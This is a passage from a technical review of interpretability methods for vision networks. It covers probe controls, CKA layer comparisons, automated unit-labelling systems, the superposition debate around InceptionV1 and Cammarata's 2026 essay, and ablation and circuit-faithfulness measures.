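| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer is slightly more accurate, but it could memorise almost anything about individual words, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the language model. The control also changed which layer looked best. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 on the first to 31.4 on the second.

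*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a flaw in this control. The score on random labels dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, so it doesn't depend only on the probe. A layer that makes words easy to tell apart helps a probe memorise their random labels, which means selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe.

Control tasks are also harder to design for images. A probe can memorise a word's random label and use it again when the word recurs, but most photographs occur only once. If every photograph gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new ones, so even a very powerful probe will pass the test. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports control scores of 10% to 16% for probes that recognised objects in a model of images and text. Such low scores are reassuring only if the random labels follow some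 pattern that a powerful probe could have memorised. Training the same probe on a network with random weights, as in the boundary experiment, seems a more useful control for vision.

Neither control shows that the network uses what the probe finds. The survey *FICNN* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023) describes a method called TCAV that partly tests this. To check whether a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes, researchers train a linear probe to separate striped images from random ones, which gives a direction in the layer. Then they move the activations for a photograph of a zebra slightly along that direction and check whether the zebra score rises. If it doesn't, the probe can detect stripes in the layer, but they probably don't matter for the classifier's answer. If it does, the cause may still not be the stripes, because the probe's direction may also contain something that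 tends to accompany them.

When a probe fails, researchers can conclude even less. The information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. The survey describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure better than comparable linear ones.

### Comparing whole layers

Unlike dissection and probes, similarity scores don't require anyone to choose concepts. They measure how closely the similarities between images in one layer match those in another, even if the layers belong to different networks and have different numbers of units.

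The most widely used score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2019. Suppose X is a table of activations for one layer, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and Y is the same for another layer. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

```
CKA(X, Y)  =  ‖Yᵀ·X‖²  /  ( ‖Xᵀ·X‖ · ‖Yᵀ·Y‖ )
```

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. For example, take two layers with two units each and four images:

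```
                image 1    image 2    image 3    image 4
X     x1           1          1         −1         −1
      x2           1         −1          1         −1

Y     y1           1          1         −1         −1
      y2           1         −1         −1          1
```

The units x1 and y1 are identical, and multiplying their entries and adding the products gives 4. Every other pair gives 0, so the numerator is 4² = 16. Each factor in the denominator is √(4² + 4²), so the denominator is 32. The score is 16/32 = 0.5, which seems right for layers that agree on one unit out of two.

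Rotating a layer's axes leaves CKA unchanged. This is useful for comparing two networks, because the same information may be spread over their units differently. But the CKA between AlexNet's last convolutional layer and Bau and colleagues' rotated version of it is also 1, the maximum, although the rotation cut the number of concepts detected by individual units by 80%. CKA can't be used to determine whether a layer's units are interpretable or what any of them represents.

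In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Maithra Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare convolutional networks with vision transformers. The early and late layers of residual networks formed clearly different groups, while the transformers' layers were much more alike from beginning to end. Roughly the first half of a residual network's layers resembled the first quarter of a transformer's. The rest resembled about the next third, and the transformer's final layers didn't closely resemble any part of the residual network.

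Raghu and colleagues gave two explanations. The first is that attention can combine distant patches even in the earliest layers. They found both long-range and local attention in those layers. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet didn't learn to attend locally in their early layers, and they classified images less accurately than those trained on far more data. The second is that a transformer adds each block's result to its input, which carries information forward almost unchanged. When they removed this shortcut from one block, the layers before it no longer resembled the layers after it.

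If most of a layer's output is a copy of its input, a high CKA score between the two is not very surprising. The layers may be similar overall even though the small changes each one adds are important. The comparison isn't wrong, but "more uniform" doesn't necessarily mean that a transformer's middle layers do little.

Godfrey and colleagues later designed a stricter version of CKA that ignores only changes in the order and scale of units. They compared pairs of residual networks trained from different random weights. Early layers were very similar by either score, but later layers were less alike by the stricter one. In another experiment, they joined the first layers of one small convolutional network to the last layers of another. When they reordered and rescaled the units at the join, accuracy fell by less than about 10 points at all but one layer. It fell even less with an unrestricted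 linear layer at the join, which suggests that two networks come fairly close to learning the same units in a different order, but don't match exactly.

### How a similarity score can mislead

CKA gives the most weight to whatever varies most. In the example with two units, suppose x1 and y1 were three times as large. Their product would be 36, and the score would rise to

```
36² / (36² + 4²)  =  1296 / 1312  =  0.99
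```

although x2 and y2 still have nothing in common. A later layer could easily rely on x2, since larger weights would make up for its smaller activations.

In 2021, Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt removed directions from a layer of a language model, starting with those that varied least. CKA hardly changed until they had removed nearly all of the directions, even though a probe's accuracy had already fallen.

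A few unusual images can influence a CKA score as much as a few large units can. Thao Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith had noticed that very large networks often contain a long run of layers with CKA scores close to 1. In 2022, they traced this to a small number of images with very large activations, which often shared something as simple as a background colour. The scores were high because the layers represented those images similarly, even though they might represent most others differently. In the same year, MohammadReza Davari and colleagues deliberately exploited such weaknesses to change CKA scores greatly with almost no change in the networks' behaviour.

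Two layers can therefore score low because of a difference that doesn't matter, or high despite one that does. Raghu and colleagues' main result has stronger support than the scores alone, because they also measured how far attention reached and tested the effect of removing a shortcut. A CKA score on its own is best treated as a reason to look more closely at two layers.

### Descriptions written by software

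Broden's fixed list of concepts can't describe a unit that responds to, say, the upper edges of round objects. In 2022, Evan Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN, which describes each unit in a short phrase. They collected human descriptions of the image regions that most excite units in several vision networks, then trained a model to produce similar descriptions for new units.

Such a model could play safe by writing "objects" every time. MILAN avoids this by choosing the description d with the highest value of

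```
log p(d | regions)  −  λ · log p(d)
```

The first term measures how well the phrase fits the regions, and the second is larger for phrases that are less common across units in general. Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.3 both for these regions and for units in general, while "dogs' snouts" has a probability of 0.1 for these regions but only 0.001 for units in general. With λ = 1, "objects" scores 0 and "dogs' snouts" scores log 100, or about 4.6.

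Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to find units that still responded to faces in networks trained on images with the faces blurred. They also improved a classifier by removing units that responded to misleading text. But MILAN uses only the image regions that excite a unit most. It can describe what those regions have in common, but it doesn't test which part of them matters. The same problem arose with the clocks that excited curve detector 3b:379.

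MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues presented in 2024, runs experiments instead. It gives a general vision-language model tools to find images that activate a unit, generate new images and edit them. If the images that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs in bow ties, MAIA can remove the bow ties and measure the activation again. Its descriptions predicted units' responses about as well as human experts' descriptions did. The researchers also built artificial units with known behaviour to check the descriptions against. They still recommend human supervision, because MAIA sometimes looked only for evidence that supported its first guess or drew conclusions from too few images.

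A successor from 2025 checks its conclusions against the network's behaviour and starts again if they don't match. Christy Li and colleagues tested it on 130 models they designed to depend on particular visual properties, such as an object's colour or background, and found that this extra step improved its results. The agent is meant to explain the whole model's answers, so it doesn't need to identify what any middle layer represents.

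All these systems make it feasible to describe thousands of units, which took the circuits group years. But if a unit responds to several unrelated things, MILAN or MAIA may describe only the most common one. Feucht and Bau (2024) also point out in *Neuron Interpretation* that a model's categories needn't match the ones researchers chose to look for.

### Explainers trained end to end

MAIA uses a general-purpose model that was not trained to understand networks. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt argues for training a model for this purpose. Researchers would train this explainer on a huge number of examples of a task that it can do well only if it has learned something about another network's internal structure. The task could be predicting the effect of an intervention or finding which units to switch off to stop some behaviour. Researchers would also design the explainer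 so that people can extract what it has learned.

Steinhardt presents trained explainers as a way to resolve a dispute between two groups of interpretability researchers. One group wants a complete, bottom-up account of a network, which Steinhardt thinks may be impossible. The other concentrates on practical problems with measurable results and, in Steinhardt's view, gives too little attention to how a network's parts combine. A trained explainer could learn the network's complicated structure and give people answers they can check. It should also improve with more data and computing power, which isn't obviously true of a person reading weights.

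Steinhardt's example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. An encoder reads a language model's activations and reduces them to a short list of active concepts. A decoder then uses only this list to predict what the language model will do or to answer a user's questions about the model. Sparse autoencoders also produce short lists like this. Steinhardt values such lists because people can inspect them, whether or not they recover the network's true features.

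One objection is that this replaces one opaque network with two. Nobody specifies what the concepts in the middle should mean, so people have to interpret them, as they do the middle layers of InceptionV1. The short list helps because it leaves less to interpret, but each entry may still mean more than one thing.

A trained explainer is in effect a very powerful probe, and the more powerful a probe is, the less its success reveals about what the network uses. Suppose an explainer receives a classifier's activations for a photograph of a husky in snow. It could detect the snow and, based on the association between huskies and snow, answer that the classifier relied on the snow. That answer would sound right even if the classifier did not use the snow.

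Steinhardt's training tasks address this problem well. An explainer that has to predict what happens when someone suppresses the snow-related activations will lose accuracy if it guesses from the picture alone. But this only helps with interventions like those in its training, and users will ask about others. Steinhardt also suggests rewarding explainers for claims that people can test, which would at least make mistakes easier to find.

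The Predictive Concept Decoder was trained on web text, so its results don't show how well the approach would work for vision. MILAN is the nearest equivalent for images, but it learns to imitate human descriptions and isn't trained to predict the effects of interventions. InceptionV1 would be a good network to test this on, because people already understand some of its circuits in detail. An explainer trained without the work on curve detectors should be able to predict which later units change after switching off unit 3b:379, and it should do much worse when given activations from a network with random weights.

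## Do single neurons carry one meaning in the deeper layers?

A short label such as "curve" or "dog's head" is accurate only for a unit that responds to one kind of thing. Many units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 seem to do so. In 2020 the people who had studied the network most closely believed that most of its deepest units responded to several unrelated things, and their belief shaped much of the later research. In October 2026 one of them, Nick Cammarata, argued that they had misread the evidence.

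### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

The most famous unit with more than one meaning is 4e:55. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues reported that it fires for cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that these have no subtle property in common, because the synthetic images for the unit contained recognisable whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called units of this kind polysemantic.

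Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to interpret. If a later unit has a large positive weight on 4e:55, a researcher can't tell from that weight whether the later unit helps detect cats or cars.

Their second example, a circuit, persuaded them that the mixing served a purpose. One unit in mixed4c detects cars by combining windows in the upper part of a patch with wheels in the lower part, and it seemed to detect nothing else. But in the next layer, the car signal went to a set of units that appeared to detect mainly dogs. The clean car unit showed that the network could already separate cars from dogs, so Olah and colleagues inferred that it mixed them to save space. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so a later layer could use the pattern of activity to distinguish them, and the layer in between didn't need a unit reserved for cars.

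### Random directions that look meaningful

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and several colleagues compared individual units in trained networks with random directions in the same layers, each a random weighted combination of all the units in the layer. They looked at the photographs that most strongly activated each unit and those that scored highest on each random direction. The photographs for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole and not in its separate units.

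There is a simple reason why a random direction can look meaningful. In a deep layer, photographs of the same kind of object tend to have similar activations. Suppose a layer has two units, and the activations are near (3, 1) for huskies, (1, 3) for teapots and (2, 0.5) for buses. The arbitrary direction (0.6, 0.8) gives

```
huskies    0.6·3 + 0.8·1    =  2.6
teapots    0.6·1 + 0.8·3    =  3.0
buses      0.6·2 + 0.8·0.5  =  1.6
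```

so its top images are all teapots, and somebody who saw only those would call it a teapot detector. It responds almost as strongly to huskies.

In Bau and colleagues' rotation test, by contrast, single units matched many more concepts than random mixtures of them did. The two findings are compatible if judging units by their top images is too easy a test. Anyone who reports that most units in a layer look meaningful should therefore also report how many random directions do.

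### How two units can store three features

Olah and colleagues called their explanation superposition. A layer can act like a larger one by storing more features than it has units, according to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 article from the AI company Anthropic.

The three vectors from the neural collapse example, which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, show how this works. They are d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and d3 = (−0.5, −0.87), and here each stands for one feature. The layer stores the sum of the vectors for the features that are present. To read a feature back, a later unit takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's vector and applies a ReLU.

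```
features present      stored           d1     d2     d3       after the ReLU
1                     (1, 0)           1     −0.5   −0.5      1     0     0
1 and 2               (0.5, 0.87)      0.5    0.5   −1        0.5   0.5   0
1, 2 and 3            (0, 0)           0      0      0        0     0     0
```

A single feature comes back perfectly, because the ReLU removes the two unwanted values of −0.5. Two features together come back at half strength, and three cancel out completely. Researchers call these errors interference.

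A network can store rare features in shared neurons with little interference, but not common ones, because rare features seldom appear in the same image. If three features occur independently and each is present in 1% of images, only about 1% of the images with any of them have more than one. If each is present in half of all images, the share is 57%.

Large layers have much more room for extra features. In the 832 dimensions of mixed4e, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.035, so one active feature changes the reading of another by about 3.5%. If n other features are active, their effects partly cancel, and the total error is roughly 0.035·√n. Suppose the layer stored 1,664 features, twice as many as it has units, and each was active 0.5% of the time. About eight would be active at once, and the typical error would be 0.1, which is small compared with a signal of 1.

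In the two-unit example, the first unit's value rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, so it has no single meaning. But some layers have what *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with individual units. The ReLU is one likely source of this basis, as Godfrey and colleagues suggested. How easy a unit is to interpret depends on whether the pressure for features to share units is stronger than the pressure for them to line up with individual units.

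A layer can have polysemantic units without being in superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a post on a research forum, gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, two features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both units respond to both features, but the features are at right angles, so they don't interfere and the layer holds no more features than it has units. The layer might also represent features nonlinearly, or build its representation from parts that don't correspond to separate features. The car circuit was important because it seemed to be evidence for superposition itself, not just for polysemantic units.

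### Taking a layer apart with a sparse autoencoder

If a layer is in superposition, its units are the wrong things to study, and researchers need another way to find its features. The usual method is a sparse autoencoder. It turns the activations x at one position into a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

```
f      =  max(0,  E·x + b)
x̂      =  D·f + c
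loss   =  ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ · (sum of the entries of f)
```

Each column of D is a direction in the layer, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D, b and c on a very large number of activations while the classifier's weights stay fixed. The loss is almost the same as in Zarka and colleagues' sparse coding, including the penalty on using many entries at once. Researchers usually fix the length of each column, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D. Unlike Zarka and colleagues' network, an autoencoder calculates the code in one step, and it describes a network already trained without such an objective.

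The sparsity penalty can itself create features. Suppose two curve detectors respond most strongly to neighbouring orientations, and a curve halfway between them gives both an activation of 0.71. A dictionary with one entry per unit needs two coefficients of 0.71, which add up to about 1.4. If the dictionary also has an entry for the direction (0.71, 0.71), one coefficient of 1 is enough. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty favours the third entry because its coefficient is smaller than the sum of the other two.

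In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill the gaps between the original ten. This shows that the layer distinguishes the intermediate orientations. It is weaker evidence that the network has more than ten curve features, because an autoencoder would probably have produced the additional detectors even if the network used only ten overlapping units. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into features with clearer meanings, which is harder to explain as a product of the autoencoder.

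Gorton later trained a dictionary on images and their rotated and mirrored copies. In mixed3b, it sorted features into families much like those the circuits group had drawn up by hand, and separated them more precisely than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did. Kim, Kim and colleagues have since applied dictionary learning to vision transformers, a newer kind of network. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, they analysed about 6,600 features from all the layers and found that the features progress from simple patterns to meaningful objects, with some specialised for curves and for positions in the image.

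There are two reasons to be cautious about dictionaries in general. First, Thomas Fel and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on similar images can produce very different dictionaries for the same vision network, which is a problem if the entries are supposed to be the network's own features. Second, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, a control like the one Alain and Bengio used for probes, and the usual summary scores often failed to distinguish the results from those for trained models. One possible explanation is that the data already consists of many sparse features, which random layers largely preserve. The same could easily happen in vision, because photographs also contain many things that rarely occur together. Some features in the trained language models clearly reflected learning, but a good average score wasn't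 enough to show that.

### No gain from scale in a 2023 test

By 2023, vision networks were far larger and more accurate than InceptionV1. Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested whether the networks' units had also become easier to understand. They compared nine networks, including GoogLeNet, ConvNeXt, vision transformers and versions of CLIP, using the same kind of prediction test as Borowski and colleagues. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units.

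None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent ones seemed somewhat harder. Larger networks and more training data didn't help, even though CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned images, over 300 times as many as the ImageNet classifiers. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that engineers had been giving up interpretability for accuracy, and that a network would be easier to interpret than the older ones only if it were designed to be.

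Tests with people are expensive, so in 2024 Zimmermann, David Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with software that measures how similar two images look. It compares each new photograph with the reference images that activate the unit most and least. If one photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the most activating images and 0.4 to the least activating, and another has 0.45 and 0.55, the differences are 0.2 and −0.1, so the software chooses the first. Its scores agreed well with people's, and a new experiment with participants confirmed that it could predict which units people would find easy or difficult.

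"Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans" scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units from 835 vision networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, and the same trade-off appeared over the course of training a single network. Interpretability also varied with the depth and width of a layer.

### Cammarata's retrained network

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published in October 2026, Cammarata reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and was by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. According to the essay, the network's architecture made its later layers learn badly, and the weak tools of the time made those layers seem even less coherent than they were.

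Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same. When the circuits group first studied the original network, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. In the retrained version, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the last-layer units easy to interpret and the rest of the network broadly interpretable too.

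The essay also describes versions of the network that cover a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition results from a shortage of units, the small versions should have the most units with mixed meanings. Cammarata reports that the units in the small versions could also be interpreted, but were less specific. For example, a small network might have one unit for all cars, while a larger one has separate units for many kinds of car. This evidence is among the more persuasive in the essay because it comes from deliberately varying the network's size and contradicts a clear prediction. It would be more persuasive if the people judging the units hadn't known the size of the network.

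Even the original architecture now looks less chaotic to Cammarata. After retraining it without the improvements, Cammarata still found messy deep layers, but the neurons that were hardest to interpret mostly responded to several closely related things instead of one.

### The two classic examples reread

Cammarata's group re-examined unit 4e:55, according to a report by Gao Yunyi (2026) for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. The group thinks the old synthetic images were misleading because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs. A search for the image that most strongly activates the unit could easily pick up whiskers or fur, and researchers took these details to be part of what the unit detects.

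The group therefore tuned the penalty so that the search produced activations like those of real photographs, and looked at what lowers the unit's value most as well as what raises it most. On this reading, 4e:55 detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat raise its value, while round things such as balls, wheels and round faces lower it.

Olah and colleagues had rejected a shared property because the synthetic images contained whiskers and shiny car bodies, so the disagreement is largely about whether those details came from the unit or from the search. But the new search also makes assumptions, since it keeps the image close to what real photographs produce. Drawings would be a better test. If the unit detects V shapes, plain Vs of different sizes and colours should excite it, as drawn curves excited the curve detectors, and a cat's face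 should excite it less as the chin is made rounder. It would also help to know how the new reading accounts for cats' legs.

The evidence from the car circuit is weaker. Cammarata's group used software agents to trace signals through the circuit and cut individual connections. They concluded that the supposed dog units detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The old synthetic images showed dogs because the network had so many dog-related units that the image search tended to end up at dogs. A car seen from the front is also symmetrical, so it ought to excite these units. According to Gao, the signal then continues to separate circuits for recognising cars and dogs.

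Superposition also requires a later unit to recover the car from the combination of dog units, and Cammarata says none does. This objection is stronger than renaming the units because it concerns the weights, which other people can check. The car circuit was the only example of its kind that Olah and colleagues presented, and Cammarata knows of no other published one. If the new account is right, superposition, a theory that guided years of research, has lost its main example in a vision network. But other examples may have gone unnoticed, since researchers who believed in superposition mostly stopped examining units one by one.

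### A layer squeezed from 480 units to ten

The group also tried to force a layer into superposition. They chose mixed3b, which has no shortcut around it, cut its 480 units to ten and retrained the network from scratch. Gao writes that all ten units were interpretable and that each responded to a broader range of features. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing the ten original curve detectors, and two responded to circular shapes.

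This result is less damaging to the superposition hypothesis than it may seem. Superposition works for rare features, and the features of mixed3b aren't rare. According to *Curve Detectors*, one of the circuits group's articles, the curve units are active at about 10% of positions. If all 480 original features were that common, around 48 would be active at any position. Ten dimensions offer so little room that random directions have a typical cosine of 0.32, so the interference would be about

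```
0.32 · √48  =  2.2
```

or more than twice the signal. A network that tried to store all 480 features in this way would recover almost nothing. Merging similar features is the sensible thing to do under either theory. A better test would squeeze a deep layer moderately, for example by halving mixed4e, where the features are rarer and the calculation above allows superposition to work.

The group also compared units with the features that sparse autoencoders extract from the same network, and found that the features responded to a range of things several times broader. If this holds up, it contradicts the usual reason for training an autoencoder, which is that its features are purer than the units. Gao also suggests that the extracted features may be artefacts of the method. That seems too sweeping as a claim about all feature dictionaries, since a broad feature can still be real and Gorton's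 results included features clearer than the units they came from.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata proposes that units come to respond to such varied things through what the essay calls recursive generalisation. During training, a unit extends from one thing to related things, and from those to others. The best example is a unit in a language model that detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Gao illustrates the idea for images with a unit that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli.

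Somebody who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the unit polysemantic. The two theories differ on how a unit's features are related. Under superposition, the features share a unit only because they rarely interfere, so knowing one gives hardly any information about the others, whereas under recursive generalisation a researcher can follow the links between them.

People can connect almost any two things through a short chain of associations, so a plausible chain found afterwards is weak evidence that a unit pairs things for a reason. If the chain is real, its middle links should appear during training before the ends that depend on them, and Cammarata says this is what happens when one watches units develop. If the network is retrained from different random weights, cats' faces should often share a unit with the fronts of cars or other V shapes, and hardly ever with something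 unconnected. Judges could also try to connect both the real contents of units and randomly shuffled ones, without knowing which were which. If they connected the shuffled ones just as often, the links they found would not be evidence that the real pairings have a reason.

The share of clean units also depends on how weak an activation the judges include. Suppose a unit's highest activation is 10, and it fires for 1,000 images, 50 of them above 5. A judge who looks at every image above half the maximum sees 50, while one who looks at the top fifth of the images sees 200, of which 150 are weak. Cammarata acknowledges that such choices change the numbers, but argues that they matter less than why several things share a unit. In Cammarata's experience, weak activations mostly add related things. This isn't always obvious, since many of the images that weakly excited the curve detector 3b:379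 seemed to contain no curve.

### Why the essay and the 2023 test disagree

Gao reports that Cammarata considers better-performing networks easier to interpret, but the 2024 comparison of 835 networks found that more accurate ones were harder to interpret. The conflict is especially clear for ConvNeXt, which was one of the nine networks found to be no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet in 2023. Gao, however, reports that more than 99% of the units in ConvNeXt's last layer are legible.

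The two sides measured different things, however.

| | 2023 test | Cammarata's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | nine existing ones, which differ in architecture and training | mainly InceptionV1, retrained with newer architecture |
| Units | a random sample of 767 | the whole last layer, for the main figure |
| Aids | images from both extremes of activation | new synthetic images, both extremes, and experiments run by software |
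| A unit passes if | people can tell which photograph excites it more | researchers can find a clear explanation |

The last row probably matters most. A unit can be predictable without having one meaning. Suppose unit 4e:55 responds to cats and cars for unrelated reasons. The nine reference images that excite it might show five cats and four cars. A participant then shown photographs of a car and a teapot would choose the car, and the unit would easily pass the test. This may be why participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did so well with InceptionV1, even though the circuits group could hardly interpret its last layer.

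A unit can also have one meaning and still score poorly. Unit 4e:55 may detect V shapes, but its reference images would then show foxes, flames and cars, which otherwise look nothing alike. A participant who doesn't notice the V has little basis for an answer. The automated score would be even less reliable, since it relies on overall visual similarity and can't pick out the shape the images share. Units in more accurate networks may well respond to more abstract properties. In that case the scores could fall even as the units became more coherent, though nobody has shown that this is the explanation.

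In networks with shortcuts around their blocks, how readable units are may also depend on where they are measured. Godfrey and colleagues found far fewer readable units in ConvNeXt than in ResNet-50, but they examined the output of whole blocks, where no ReLU follows. There is more reason to expect units inside a block, just after its nonlinear step, to line up with features. If Cammarata's figures come from inside the blocks, both findings could be right.

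The 2023 result still matters because it rests on thousands of judgements by people with no stake in the outcome, while the 99–100% figure rests on the judgement of researchers who were hoping to find legible units and had far more powerful tools. The obvious next step is to give participants the explanations that Cammarata's group wrote for the retrained network's units, along with explanations of random directions produced with the same tools, and ask them to predict responses to new photographs. If participants predicted the units' responses far more accurately than those of the random directions, and more accurately than those of units in the original InceptionV1, the essay's main claim about vision would be much more secure.

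### The critics, and language models

Many researchers welcomed the essay, but *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, lists several who did not think it changed much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said that it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Potts's criticism is fair to the broader claims but too harsh on the vision experiments, which include controlled changes to a network's architecture and size. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and worried that the public would get an unrealistic picture. Hilton's point would hold even if every unit had a clear meaning, because knowing what units detect doesn't explain how they produce an answer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think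 it greatly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Cammarata agrees that some readers took the claims too far and that how much combinations of units matter is still an open question.

Much of the argument has since moved to language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of unit "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a unit's positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% have two related functions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to the essay, reports that units are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely, and it includes the comparison with random directions that such claims need. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what units add to the model's output and found that a unit adds two unrelated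 concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A unit can still serve unrelated purposes at different times. For example, the same unit helps to produce "John" for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their units for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a full explanation of its answers is longer even if every unit is clear. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that both sides may be partly right, because transformers probably use something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that carries information from block to block, but not in the units inside the blocks, where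 the interference would do too much damage.

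## Do the parts found add up to what the network does?

Even if researchers knew what every unit detects, they would still have to show that those units account for the network's answers. The simplest test is to remove some units and see what the network gets wrong.

### Removing units one at a time

In 2018 Ari Morcos and three colleagues at DeepMind ablated units in several image classifiers by fixing their activations at a constant value. They wanted to know whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important, and measured this preference with a selectivity index:

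```
selectivity  =  (a − b) / (a + b)
```

Here a is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and b is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for huskies and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

The index was a poor guide to a unit's importance, since removing highly selective units harmed overall accuracy no more than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying only highly selective units may be misguided.

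Bolei Zhou and three co-workers repeated the test in the same year and got the same result for overall accuracy. But when they looked at each class separately, they found that removing a single unit could greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes. The unit's selectivity, together with other properties, predicted well which classes would be affected. Overall accuracy can't show these losses. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of five ImageNet classes and leaves the other 995 unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points.

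So the two results are compatible, and the second is more relevant to circuits research, which makes claims about particular units and particular kinds of image. For example, Olah reported that removing one dog-head unit caused errors on animals facing right.

In 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Morcos argued that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and should state in advance which results would prove them wrong. They had already applied this advice to their own work on selectivity. An ablation shows only what a finished network does without a unit, so they trained new networks with an extra term in the loss that encouraged or discouraged selective units. In a small residual network for CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity to two fifths of its usual level without losing accuracy. When they reduced it almost to zero, accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Encouraging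 selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

This is strong evidence that a classifier doesn't need units devoted to single classes in its middle layers, but much weaker evidence against units with a clear meaning. Curves appear in photographs of many classes, so even a perfect curve detector would have a low selectivity index.

Ablation can also miss an important unit. Suppose two units both detect snouts, and the next layer uses whichever signal is larger. Removing one unit changes nothing, even though removing both would badly hurt the network's performance. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give such redundancy as one reason researchers seldom find parts that are strictly necessary. They recommend also running the opposite test, in which only the chosen parts stay active.

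### How software finds and scores a circuit

The circuits group found its circuits by reading the network's weights. Newer methods search automatically for the parts of a network that matter for a chosen behaviour, such as recognising huskies. They estimate the importance of each part or connection, keep the most important ones, and measure how much of the behaviour remains when only those are active.

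Estimating importance by cutting each connection in turn is slow, so many methods use gradients instead. If a feature's activation is 3, compared with a typical value of 0.5, and the husky score rises by 0.8 per unit of activation, the feature's estimated contribution is 0.8 × (3 − 0.5) = 2. This estimate is approximate because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a large change may switch later ReLUs on or off.

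To test the result, researchers replace the parts outside the circuit with neutral values, such as their typical activations. Imagine a network with 2,000 features, of which the method has selected 60:

```
husky score
whole network                              10
every feature at its neutral value          2
only the 60 selected features active        8
all features except those 60 active         6

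faithfulness                (8 − 2) / (10 − 2)  =  0.75
remaining without circuit   (6 − 2) / (10 − 2)  =  0.50
size                        60 / 2,000          =  3%
```

The circuit alone produces three quarters of the evidence for a husky. If the circuit were complete, removing it would leave no evidence, but half remains, so other features must also be able to produce evidence for a husky.

Researchers don't use these words consistently. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of the behaviour the parts account for, and call the other two properties sufficiency and necessity. Their formulas also leave out the neutral baseline of 2, so the same circuit would have a sufficiency of 8/10 = 0.8 and a necessity of 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same formulas and neutral values.

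A circuit can also score highly despite errors if they cancel out. If it omits an ear detector that adds 2 to the husky score and a cat detector that subtracts 2, its husky score still matches the network's.

### Concepts traced from layer to layer

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis look for groups of similar activations instead of single units. Their method handles one class at a time. Starting at the last layer, it divides each image into regions with similar activations, then subdivides those regions at each earlier layer. It then clusters the regions from all the images, and each cluster counts as a concept.

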